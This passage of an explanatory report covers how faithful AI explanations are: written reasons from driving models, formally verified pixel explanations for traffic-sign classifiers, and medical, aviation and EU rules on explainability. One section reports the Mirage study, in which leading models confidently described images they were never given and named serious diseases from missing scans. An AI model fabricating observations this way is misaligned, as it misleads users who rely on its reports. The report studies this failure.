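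These trials show that when written reasons influence the driving, a mistake in the text can cause a crash. They probably overstate the danger, since Alpamayo had learned from real roads and the simulated images were unfamiliar to it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined a single real scene and found that replacing Alpamayo-1.5's reasons did not change its trajectory. The three studies are compatible if the text matters most when the images give the model little useful information.

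Chembu and colleagues mainly tested whether models that correctly answer questions about causes in traffic also plan good trajectories. Across 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was −0.1, and they concluded that language and planning are decoupled. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link is still possible. Comparing models also cannot show whether the reasons any one model gives influence the trajectory it plans.

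### Taking the image away

A written reason should change when the object it mentions is removed from the image. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that each driving model had named, including its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasons no longer mentioned the object, so the text did depend on the image. However, the new trajectory did not always match the new reason. In one case, the reason changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

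General-purpose models can do much worse. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described details of the missing images in more than 60% of cases. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro often named serious diseases such as melanoma.

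On six standard tests of image understanding, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, because the wording of a question often gives away the answer, so correct answers did not reveal the problem. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading image models and scored over ten percentage points higher than radiologists. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those based on real X-rays, so a convincing description of a shadow in a lung is not evidence that a model used the image.

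Training can reduce this fault. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the share of answers given without valid image evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's scan. The models also refused some questions about valid images. Even with the right image, a model may not base its answer on what it writes about the image. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that corrupting the visual steps in a model's reasoning hardly changed its answers, while altering the text steps changed them considerably.

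### What nuReasoning scores

Motional also helped to create a benchmark for driving models that reason in words. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, of difficult situations on real roads. The annotations cover the positions of objects, the reasons for the car's decision, and the risks of other actions it could have taken.

A language model drafted the reasons with access to what the car did next, and human experts checked them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations do not recover the driver's intentions. A model trained on them learns to give plausible reasons for good driving, which may not be the reasons the driver had.

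The benchmark scores answers and trajectories separately. The answers are mostly choices, numbers and coordinates, which a program can mark. For reasons in free text, it uses word overlap with a reference answer as an auxiliary measure. This is a weak check because "brake for the pedestrian" and "brake for the cyclist" share three of their four words but give different causes.

The planning score for a trajectory is

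collision · road · (0.3 · progress + 0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · similarity).

Each part of the score ranges from 0 to 1. "Collision" is high when the car causes no crash, "road" is high when the car stays where it is allowed to drive, and "similarity" compares the trajectory with the recorded one. A safe trajectory with a progress of 0.9, a comfort of 1 and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.27 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.77. If the collision part is 0, the total is 0. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the test cannot show how they would react to the car.

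Huang and colleagues trained versions of their driving model, nuVLA, with and without the reasoning annotations. The planning scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reasoning used in training | Generated reasons while planning | Planning score | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 65.0 | – |
| Decisions | No | 70.9 | 0.20 s |
| Decisions | Yes | 70.2 | 1.71 s |
| All three types | No | 73.1 | – |

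Training on reasons clearly improved the trajectories, even though most versions never generated a reason while planning. The version that generated reasons produced slightly worse trajectories and took over eight times as long, a delay of 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 21 metres in that time.

Neither score measures faithfulness, because the benchmark does not test whether changing a model's reason changes the trajectory. The models that answered the questions were also separate from the nuVLA planners, so even perfect answers would not explain why a planner chose its trajectory.

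## Traffic-sign classifiers whose explanations are proved

Researchers tested the driving models by altering a reason or an image in a few ways and measuring the effect. A mathematical proof can cover every alteration within a stated range, which no number of tests can do. So far, these proofs are practical only for much smaller networks, like those that classify small, cropped photographs of traffic signs.

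The proofs concern sufficient explanations, also called abductive explanations. A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that guarantees the label. As long as those pixels keep their values, the classifier gives the same label however the others vary within the range. In symbols, a set A is sufficient for an image x and a range ε if

label(x′) = label(x) for every image x′ with x′_i = x_i for i in A, and |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for all other i.

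The set of all pixels always qualifies, because no pixels are left to vary. Researchers therefore look for a minimal set, from which no single pixel can be removed without losing the guarantee.

### Several correct answers

Take the two-input unit f = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) again, with both inputs at 1, and suppose that it decides "yes" when its output is above 0.5. The minimal explanation depends on how far the inputs may move:

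| Each input may move by | Lowest output if both vary | Lowest output if one stays at 1 | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | The empty set |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Either x1 or x2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Both x1 and x2 |

For a range of 0.3, either x1 or x2 alone is a correct minimal explanation, so an explanation that contains only x1 does not mean that the unit ignores x2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the two inputs equal credit, but a minimal explanation has to leave one of them out.

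### Freeing one pixel at a time

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a program of the same name that builds such sets. The program starts with every pixel fixed and visits the pixels in order. At each one, it runs a verifier, which tries to prove that the label stays the same when that pixel and all those already freed vary within the range. If the proof succeeds, VeriX frees the pixel; otherwise, the pixel stays in the explanation.

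If VeriX visited x1 first in the two-input unit, with a range of 0.3, it would free x1, because the output cannot fall below 0.7 while x2 stays at 1. It could not then free x2 as well, because the output could fall to 0.4, so the explanation would be x2. If it visited x2 first, the explanation would be x1. VeriX needs only one pass through the pixels, because a pixel that can change the label when few others vary can also do so when more vary. When a proof fails, the verifier can supply a counterexample, an altered image within the range that gets a different label.

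The visiting order can also affect the size of the explanation. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if x1 is 1, or if x2 and x3 are both 1. All three inputs are 1, but each may fall to 0. If VeriX visits x1 first, it frees x1 and must keep both x2 and x3. If it visits x2 and x3 first, it frees both and keeps only x1. Both explanations are minimal, but one is twice as large. Finding the smallest set can mean searching through a very large number of minimal ones.

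VeriX therefore changes each pixel in turn, measures the effect on the classifier's confidence, and then visits the least influential pixels first. On handwritten digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. The difference was smaller for traffic signs, at 357 pixels compared with 384 for a random order, out of 1,024. The traffic-sign network had two small convolutional layers, recognised the ten most common signs in a German collection, and was 94% accurate.

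The explanations for signs mostly stayed inside the sign and marked features such as the arrow of "keep right" or the number on a speed limit sign. For "road work" and "no passing", they marked the white area around the dark shapes. Explanations for digits also included many black background pixels, which makes sense because white pixels in the wrong places could turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3.

### Why the proofs are slow

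Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. If the allowed changes could switch 20 ReLUs either way, there are about a million combinations to consider, and for 100 ReLUs about 10³⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Modern verifiers avoid checking most combinations of ReLU states by calculating a lower bound on the margin between the correct label's logit and the logits of the other labels. If the bound is above zero, the label cannot change. If not, the verifier picks a ReLU and calculates a separate bound for each of its two states.

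Skipping the separate cases saves time but can miss a valid proof. Suppose a pixel x has the value 1 and may change by up to 0.5, two hidden units h1 and h2 both equal ReLU(x), and the margin is 2·h1 − h2. The true margin equals x, so it never falls below 0.5. The simplest method bounds each unit separately, between 0.5 and 1.5, and combines the worst cases to get a lower bound of 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the proof fails and the pixel stays in the explanation unnecessarily. The explanation still guarantees the label but may not be minimal.

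An approximate verifier increased the average explanation for digits from 181 to 331 pixels but cut the time from 175 to 106 seconds. For traffic signs, it increased the average from 357 to 385 pixels and saved no time. Approximation still allowed Wu and colleagues to explain a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLUs, but each image took almost two and a half hours.

An improved version, VeriX+, tries to free whole batches of pixels with one proof and halves a batch if the proof fails. It also calculates the order in which it visits pixels from the range of changes that the proof will cover. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), Wu, Li and colleagues report explanations up to 38% smaller on traffic signs and time savings of up to 90% on digits. They also found that an explanation's size helps identify wrong predictions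 and unfamiliar images.

### From minutes to seconds on small networks

Consecutive proofs differ by only a pixel or a batch, so much of the work is repetitive. FaVeX, a program first released in December 2025, reuses the cases into which the verifier divided the previous problem. It also looks for a counterexample by starting from the altered image that came closest to changing the label last time and varying only the new pixels. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give these averages:

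| Network | ReLUs | Images | Range | Pixels in explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 20 | Traffic signs | 5% | 352 of 1,024 | 26 seconds |
| Fully connected | 100 | Traffic signs | 10% | 287 of 1,024 | 30 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 24,600 | Small photographs | 3% | 462 of 1,024 | 19 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | Small photographs | 6% | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

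On traffic signs, FaVeX was 13 to 16 times as fast as VeriX+'s batch method when both used the same verifier. The results for the convolutional networks are less certain because they come from samples of only ten and three photographs. Developers had also trained these networks in a way that makes proofs easier.

For the larger networks, FaVeX uses a different definition of an explanation. If the verifier runs out of time on a pixel, older methods keep that pixel fixed in later checks. On the seven-layer network, that approach took over seven hours per photograph and produced no counterexamples, so it was unclear which pixels in the explanation mattered. FaVeX instead labels such a pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. It found them for 467 of the 733 pixels in its explanation and left 266 unknown. Holding all 733 fixed still guarantees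 the label, but they cover 72% of the photograph, so the explanation is of little use to a person.

### A stop sign read as a speed limit

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, describe a classifier that correctly recognises a stop sign. The most likely wrong label is "no passing", but "60 km/h" would be far more dangerous. VeriX has to rule out every wrong label, so the most likely mistake can determine its explanation even if that mistake is fairly harmless.

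In the ViTaX method, the user names the dangerous label, and the program ranks the pixels by the size of their gradient for that label's logit. It then looks for the longest list, starting from the top of the ranking, whose pixels can all vary, with the rest fixed, while the correct label provably scores higher than the dangerous one. If a list fails, the program tries a shorter one, and if the list passes, it tries a longer one, so about a dozen proofs are enough.

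ViTaX's guarantee applies when only the marked pixels change, whereas VeriX's applies when only the unmarked pixels change. For a "straight ahead" sign, ViTaX marked one side of the arrow's shaft when the dangerous label was "turn left" and the other side when it was "turn right".

Wang and colleagues tested ViTaX on a network with one convolutional layer, which recognised 43 kinds of sign with 85% accuracy. For a range of about 10%, ViTaX took 47 seconds per image and marked 31 pixels on average, compared with 1,536 seconds and 765 pixels for VeriX.

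The time saving is real, but it comes partly from proving much less. Wang and colleagues also count the smaller number of pixels as an advantage, which is misleading. A small set is a strong result for VeriX because it means that a few pixels determine the label, but a weak result for ViTaX because it means that only a few pixels can safely vary. In one of their comparisons, an approximate verifier reduced the average set from 130 pixels to 111 only because it could prove less.

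The proof also covers only the label the user named. For a 50 km/h sign, ViTaX found pixels that could vary without the network switching to "end of 80 km/h limit", but it could not rule out a switch to "60 km/h" under the same changes.

Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to networks with up to 694,000 parameters, taking about a minute per digit. For these networks they used a different verifier, CP-Star, which comes from a paper on probabilistic robustness, so the guarantees for these networks appear to be statistical rather than proved.

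### What the proof does not cover

A person chooses the range of allowed pixel changes, and the explanation can depend on that choice. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes of only 1% to an image of a handwritten 0, no pixel had to stay fixed, so the explanation was empty. At 5%, some pixels had to stay fixed, and the shape of the 0 began to appear in the explanation. Their main results for traffic signs used a range of 0.5%, which is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and far less than the change caused by a shadow or a sticker.

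The requirement that some pixels keep their exact values is also unrealistic for a camera. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, a task for which a real system would need certification. Their proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation, including many on the centreline, do not change, and lets the others vary by up to 5%. They suggest, based on that 5% range, that changes in brightness due to weather would not compromise taxiing, but different weather would change the pixels in the explanation too.

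A proof also does not show that the label is correct, since VeriX explains wrong labels in the same way as right ones. The proof does not show what the marked pixels mean either. Visiting the pixels in a random order produces larger and less sensible sets with exactly the same guarantee, and no set shows whether the colour or the shape of its pixels mattered.

An explanation can also be proved correct when the classifier relies on a shortcut. If a classifier labels any photograph with a certain copyright tag "horse", the tag's pixels are a sufficient explanation and the horse's pixels can vary freely, so the explanation would reveal the fault. But suppose that the classifier accepts either a horse or a tag, like the three-input classifier that needed either x1 or the other two. Depending on the order in which it visits the pixels, VeriX might free the tag and mark only the horse. The proof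 would correctly show that the tag was not needed for this photograph, but the classifier would still label a tagged photograph of a car "horse".

### Guarantees that hold for most images

ResNet-50, the common network from the heat-map tests, is too large for these proofs. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, instead offer a guarantee that holds for a chosen share of images, such as 90%. Their method needs only a heat map and the ability to run the network:

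1. Take a set of calibration images that the developers did not use for training.
2. For each one, find the highest threshold at which the pixels with attributions above it still produce the original label. Replace all other pixels with a fixed baseline, such as the average colour.
3. Choose a common threshold low enough that about 90% of the images have their own threshold at or above it.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel whose attribution reaches the common threshold.

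If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its own threshold has about a 90% chance of being at or above the common one. When it is, the explanation contains a group of pixels that was enough to preserve the label. The guarantee holds even if the heat map is poor, but the explanation is usually larger. Alkhatib and Lowry tested five kinds of heat map on six image collections. FastSHAP, a quick way to estimate Shapley values, performed best. Keeping whole segments worked better than keeping single pixels.

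This guarantee is much weaker than VeriX's. It allows about one explanation in ten to fail, without identifying which. It covers only one replacement for the missing pixels, whereas VeriX covers every combination of values in its range. As with deletion scores, the altered images may be unlike anything the network saw in training. The explanation can also contain pixels beyond the group that was enough, and these could change the label again, for instance by showing part of another object.

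The guarantee also depends on new images resembling the calibration images. It could fail for a traffic-sign classifier calibrated on clear days and used in fog, or for a medical classifier used at a new hospital. VeriX constructs a new proof for each image, so the proof does not depend on where the image came from.

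## What medical, aviation and European rules ask for

A company must convince a regulator that an image classifier is safe before using it in a hospital or a cockpit. As of December 2026, none of the main US and European rules requires the company to explain every label the network gives. Regulators mainly ask for evidence of performance and information that helps people use the system properly. The closest thing to a personal right to an explanation is Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which excludes medical devices and does not address what happened inside a network.

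### Software that reads medical images in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the four conditions for the exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
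2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for those recommendations and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition comes close to requiring an explanation. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm, its data and its test results, and says doctors also benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the particular patient. Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition, because a doctor would have no time to check.

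But software must meet all four conditions, and a program that reads X-rays fails the first, so it remains a device no matter how well it explains its output. The FDA gives the example of a program that drafts a report, including a diagnosis, from a radiologist's written findings. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against this program, but would if it also analysed the image to produce the findings. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, so a phone app that checks moles is also a device.

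The FDA issued detailed draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. It had still not finalized the guidance in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency had made finishing it a priority for the coming year. Even the final version will contain recommendations, not binding rules.

In the draft, the FDA treats explanations as optional. It says visual explanations can make a device more transparent, but poorly designed ones "could also significantly mislead users", so manufacturers should test them on the people who will use them. The agency also accepts that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for users to completely understand the basis of its recommendations.

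It is much more specific about performance. Manufacturers should fix the test plan in advance, keep the test data separate from the training data and check results for different groups of patients. They should also judge the main result by its 95% confidence interval rather than by a single figure. For example, a device that has to detect more than 80% of cases does not pass if it detects 85 of 100, because the interval runs from about 78% to 92%. If it detects 340 of 400, the rate is the same, but the device passes because the larger sample narrows the interval to between about 81.5% and 88.5%.

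The draft also covers how a device can appear more accurate than it is by rejecting poor-quality images before classifying the rest, as many programs do. Suppose a program would classify all of 80 easy images and half of 20 difficult ones correctly, which is 90% overall. If it rejects the difficult images as "low quality", its measured accuracy rises to 100%. The FDA suggests repeating the calculation with every rejected image counted as an error, which here gives 80%.

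### What the public record contains

Published summaries of cleared devices rarely mention explanations. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and found evidence of explainability in 3.5% of them, compared with 57.6% for robustness. The count covers all AI devices, not only those that read images. It also reflects only what the summaries disclose, and a device may display a heat map that its summary leaves out.

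The need for an explanation also depends on the product. *The clinician-AI interface*, a 2024 study, sorted 104 cleared products for interpreting medical images by their purpose. The largest group, 59%, performed triage, moving urgent cases up a radiologist's list, and another 19% marked possible abnormalities. A radiologist normally reads a triaged scan anyway, so the main danger is that an urgent case waits too long because the program did not flag it. Heat maps on the flagged scans cannot reveal these missed cases.

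If regulators rely on performance instead, the public evidence for performance should be good. It is often thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 devices cleared up to 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology:

| Information in the public summary | Devices |
|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 (53.3%) |
| Number of patients or samples | 323 (46.7%) |
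| Where the study took place | 127 (18.4%) |
| Demographic characteristics | 31 (4.5%) |
| A randomised trial | 6 (0.9%) |

A hospital that doesn't know where a device was tested, or the characteristics of the patients, cannot tell whether the test resembled its own conditions. The FDA may have seen more than it published, since it also receives manufacturers' reports that doctors do not have access to, according to researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The researchers want the agency to require companies to register trials of moderate-risk and high-risk devices in advance.

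### Developers, investigators and pilots

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) pays more attention to explanations than the FDA does. Its concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance for future certification and not yet law, distinguishes between the groups of people who need explanations. Developers and certifiers need to find faults before an aircraft flies. Investigators need recorded data to reconstruct what a system did before an accident. Pilots need short, clear explanations early enough to help them decide whether to follow the system's output.

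The same method will rarely suit every audience. A proof that takes an hour, like some of those for small photographs, might be useful to an investigator but not to a pilot on approach. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should work out which outputs need an explanation for the crew and at what level of detail.

Most of the guidance concerns the development process, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes as W-shaped. Aviation engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests of each level. EASA adds steps for preparing the data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. Applicants should set a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data, and show that it remains stable throughout its intended operating conditions, including rare cases.

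The required rigour depends on what a failure could do. Aviation uses five design assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At level C, a failure could considerably increase the crew's workload or cause minor injuries. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that a neural network for recognising runway signs is compatible with the conventional process up to level C. The design used two different networks to make it less likely that both would make the same error, and it did not require anyone to explain how either network recognised a sign.

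This was a research demonstration, not an approved product. Christensen and colleagues say the standard verification methods are not enough for levels A and B. A sign reader that only advises a pilot might stay at level C, but one that steers the aircraft presumably would not.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because of their use, and an annex lists these uses, which include identifying people from a distance by their faces. Three articles bear on explanations:

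- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output. The instructions must describe its accuracy and limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means it has of explaining its output.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one possible aid.
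- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers the listed uses but not regulated products. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that a patient therefore cannot use it to ask why a scanner's software reported a tumour. The review also warns against reading a universal right to an explanation into the EU's data protection regulation, whose transparency duties cover only certain automated decisions. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, because these have their own safety laws.

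An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 is also postponed, because it is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same definition of "high-risk".

### A wrong match

Suppose that in 2028, police in an EU country have a blurred picture of a thief from a shop's camera. A face-recognition network turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for a million people in a database, and reports everyone with a similarity score above 0.70. If two different people score that high in one of 200,000 comparisons, the search will produce about five wrong matches. If the thief is not in the database, every match is wrong. The police arrest a woman who scored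 0.74 but was in another city during the theft.

Article 86 would let her ask the police for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of their decision. A proper answer might be that the system listed her second of five candidates, that an officer thought the pictures looked alike, and that the police had no other evidence. She could also ask whether two qualified people had separately confirmed the match, as Article 14 requires before anyone acts on this kind of identification. But EU or national law can waive that check for the police as disproportionate, and other laws can restrict her right to an explanation.

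The answer would not have to explain why the network rated the two faces as similar, though present methods could explain part of it. BiLRP, which Kauffmann and colleagues used to trace the similarity of two garbage trucks to a logo, could show which parts of one face the network had matched with which parts of the other. If it marked her glasses, an analyst could edit them out of both pictures and compare the faces again. A fall in the similarity score from 0.74 to 0.58 would show that the match had depended on the glasses, provided the editing had changed nothing else.

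This would help her argue that the match was weak. A map that marked the eyes and nose would not help, even if it was faithful, because different people can have similar eyes and noses. She would probably gain more from the number of wrong matches the system produces with pictures this blurred, its error rate for people of her age and skin colour, and a new search with another frame of the video, none of which requires looking inside the network.

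The result would be different at an automatic passport gate, which only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes systems whose sole purpose is that kind of verification, so a traveller whom the gate wrongly rejected could not invoke Article 86 on that basis.

### How engineers argue for safety without explanations

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends existing vehicle safety standards to AI. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of standard, and is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Manufacturers that follow it set safety requirements for the AI component, collect suitable data, test the component, monitor it in use, and use the evidence to argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Explainability can support that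 argument, but manufacturers need not explain every individual decision, such as each time a car brakes.

Medicine, aviation and road transport rely on similar kinds of evidence. Engineers start by defining the operating conditions. For a system that reads runway signs, these might be daylight, a clean lens and visibility of at least a kilometre. These conditions determine what the tests have to cover and when the system should switch itself off.

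Testing alone can seldom prove that a failure rate is extremely low. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a thousand passes show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. For critical functions such as flight control, aviation rules allow no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

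*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical shortcut for estimating how often a network fails. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure rate and a range of conditions. A program, RoMA, would then make many small random changes to an input and record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change. It fits a bell curve to these numbers, and the share of the curve above a danger threshold is the estimated failure rate. For example, if the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.06, a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations above the average, and the estimated failure rate is about one in 3.5 million.

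The method works on commercial models whose internals are secret. On small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates came within 1% of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. But a thousand samples contain almost no information about events that happen once in millions of tries, so the result depends on the bell curve holding far beyond the sampled data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the numbers do not always follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. They still describe the result as a definitive upper bound, which is too strong. The random changes must also resemble those that occur in practice, and small changes to pixels do not resemble fog or a new type of scanner.

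Run-time monitors check the system while it is working. A simple one might measure each camera image's brightness and reject images outside the tested range. Another runs several separately trained networks on the same image and measures how much they disagree. If five networks put the probability of a tumour at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, a doctor should check the image before anyone uses their average of 0.62. But all five may have learned the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer.

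Independent safeguards limit the harm when a network fails. In the self-driving car test, the backup brake stopped the car in front of a cyclist the planner had ignored. Safety Nets, the design that Christensen and colleagues studied, adds a safeguard to programs that tell pilots how to avoid a collision. A table holds the correct advice for every situation, but one reduced version still takes up over two gigabytes, and a current flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, with some errors. Engineers run the network on every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a small extra table. In flight, the program checks the extra table first and uses the network only if the situation is not there.

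In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the entries. The whole system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The system's advice is correct for every entry, whatever the network has learned, but this guarantee does not automatically extend to situations between two entries.

Image classifiers can't use this design, because nobody has a table of correct answers for all images. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different forms. Safeguards for image classifiers have to be separate sensors, second networks or people, and these may fail at the same time as the classifier. Suppose a camera system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are unrelated, they fail together once in a million uses. But if both fail only in fog, which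 is present in 1% of uses, and each then fails one time in ten, they fail together once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often.

### Should regulators require explanations?

The case for requiring validated performance rather than explanations is partly practical, because anyone can repeat a test of whether a failure rate meets a set limit, but there is no agreed pass mark for explanations. The review for radiologists cites a survey of 490 deep-learning studies in radiology, of which 179 used explanation methods but only one formally measured the quality of the explanations. If the law required an explanation, a manufacturer could comply by adding a heat map that barely depends on the network. Doctors might then trust the device more without getting better at noticing its mistakes, as several of the clinician studies found.

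Supporters of explanations reply that a performance test covers only the conditions in the test data. The COVID-19 classifiers, for example, did very well on familiar data while relying partly on markers on the X-rays. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, see certification as one of the main uses of explanation methods, because these methods let people audit automated systems. They add that explanations can be illusory and must themselves be tested for faithfulness and stability.

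The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different audiences. Heat maps have mostly helped researchers who examine many cases and then edit images, rather than doctors who see one result at a time. A rule could require developers to search for shortcuts in this way and report what they find, without requiring an explanation on the doctor's screen. Performance tests would still be needed, partly because they reveal faults that no heat map shows, such as the badly set threshold that Chapagai and colleagues found.

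### Two guarantees that fail under different conditions

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (August 2026), Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis proved that two models can get identical results on every measure of their predictions and still differ greatly in how they reach them and how they behave later. These measures include accuracy, AUC and conformal guarantees like the one Alkhatib and Lowry used.

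The proof uses an input, v, that represents a copyright tag and is always 0 in the test data because no test image has the tag. The reliable model's score is x, and the faulty model's score is x + 5v. A positive score means "horse". The models' scores are identical on every test image, so no statistic computed from those predictions can tell the models apart. When a tag appears in use, v becomes 1. A picture of a car with x = −2 then gets −2 from the reliable model but 3 from the faulty one, which labels it a horse. The gradient with respect to v reveals the difference in advance, because it is 0 for the reliable model and 5 for the faulty one.

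Shakhovska and colleagues say that this proves such pairs of models exist, not that they are common. They also show that the argument still nearly holds if v is almost always zero. In one check, the difference in conformal coverage stayed below 0.005, while the difference in their measure of the explanations stayed near 0.4.

They conclude that detecting this kind of fault requires access to a model's internals. That is true only for someone limited to the model's predictions on a fixed set of test images. An auditor who can choose new inputs could paste a tag into a picture and see the score rise by 5, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the sports car, but it is hard to know in advance that a tag is worth trying.

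The gradient does not always reveal the fault either. Suppose the faulty model's score is x + 10 · ReLU(v − 0.5). At v = 1 this again adds 5, but at v = 0 the ReLU blocks the signal and the gradient is 0, as in the reliable model. A heat map of any test image would not show the fault, much like the heat maps of untagged X-rays in Adebayo and colleagues' study.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested whether a guarantee on predictions and a guarantee on explanations still held as conditions became worse. The guarantee on predictions failed when the data drifted away from the training data, while the one on explanations failed when training data were scarce or when engineers had compressed the model to save memory. The researchers therefore propose trusting a system only where both guarantees hold. For example, if predictions stay reliable up to a drift of 0.3 on some scale and explanations up to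 0.6, the limit for drift is 0.3. With compression, the explanations may become unreliable first and so determine the limit.

This is a good argument for monitoring both, but the guarantee on explanations is weaker than its name suggests. In the experiments, it measured how far a model's pattern of important inputs had moved from a reference pattern. If a classifier had relied on a hospital's markers from the start, the reference pattern would include that reliance, so the classifier would pass as long as the reliance didn't change. Someone would still have to check, by altering images or in some other way, that the reference model used the right evidence.
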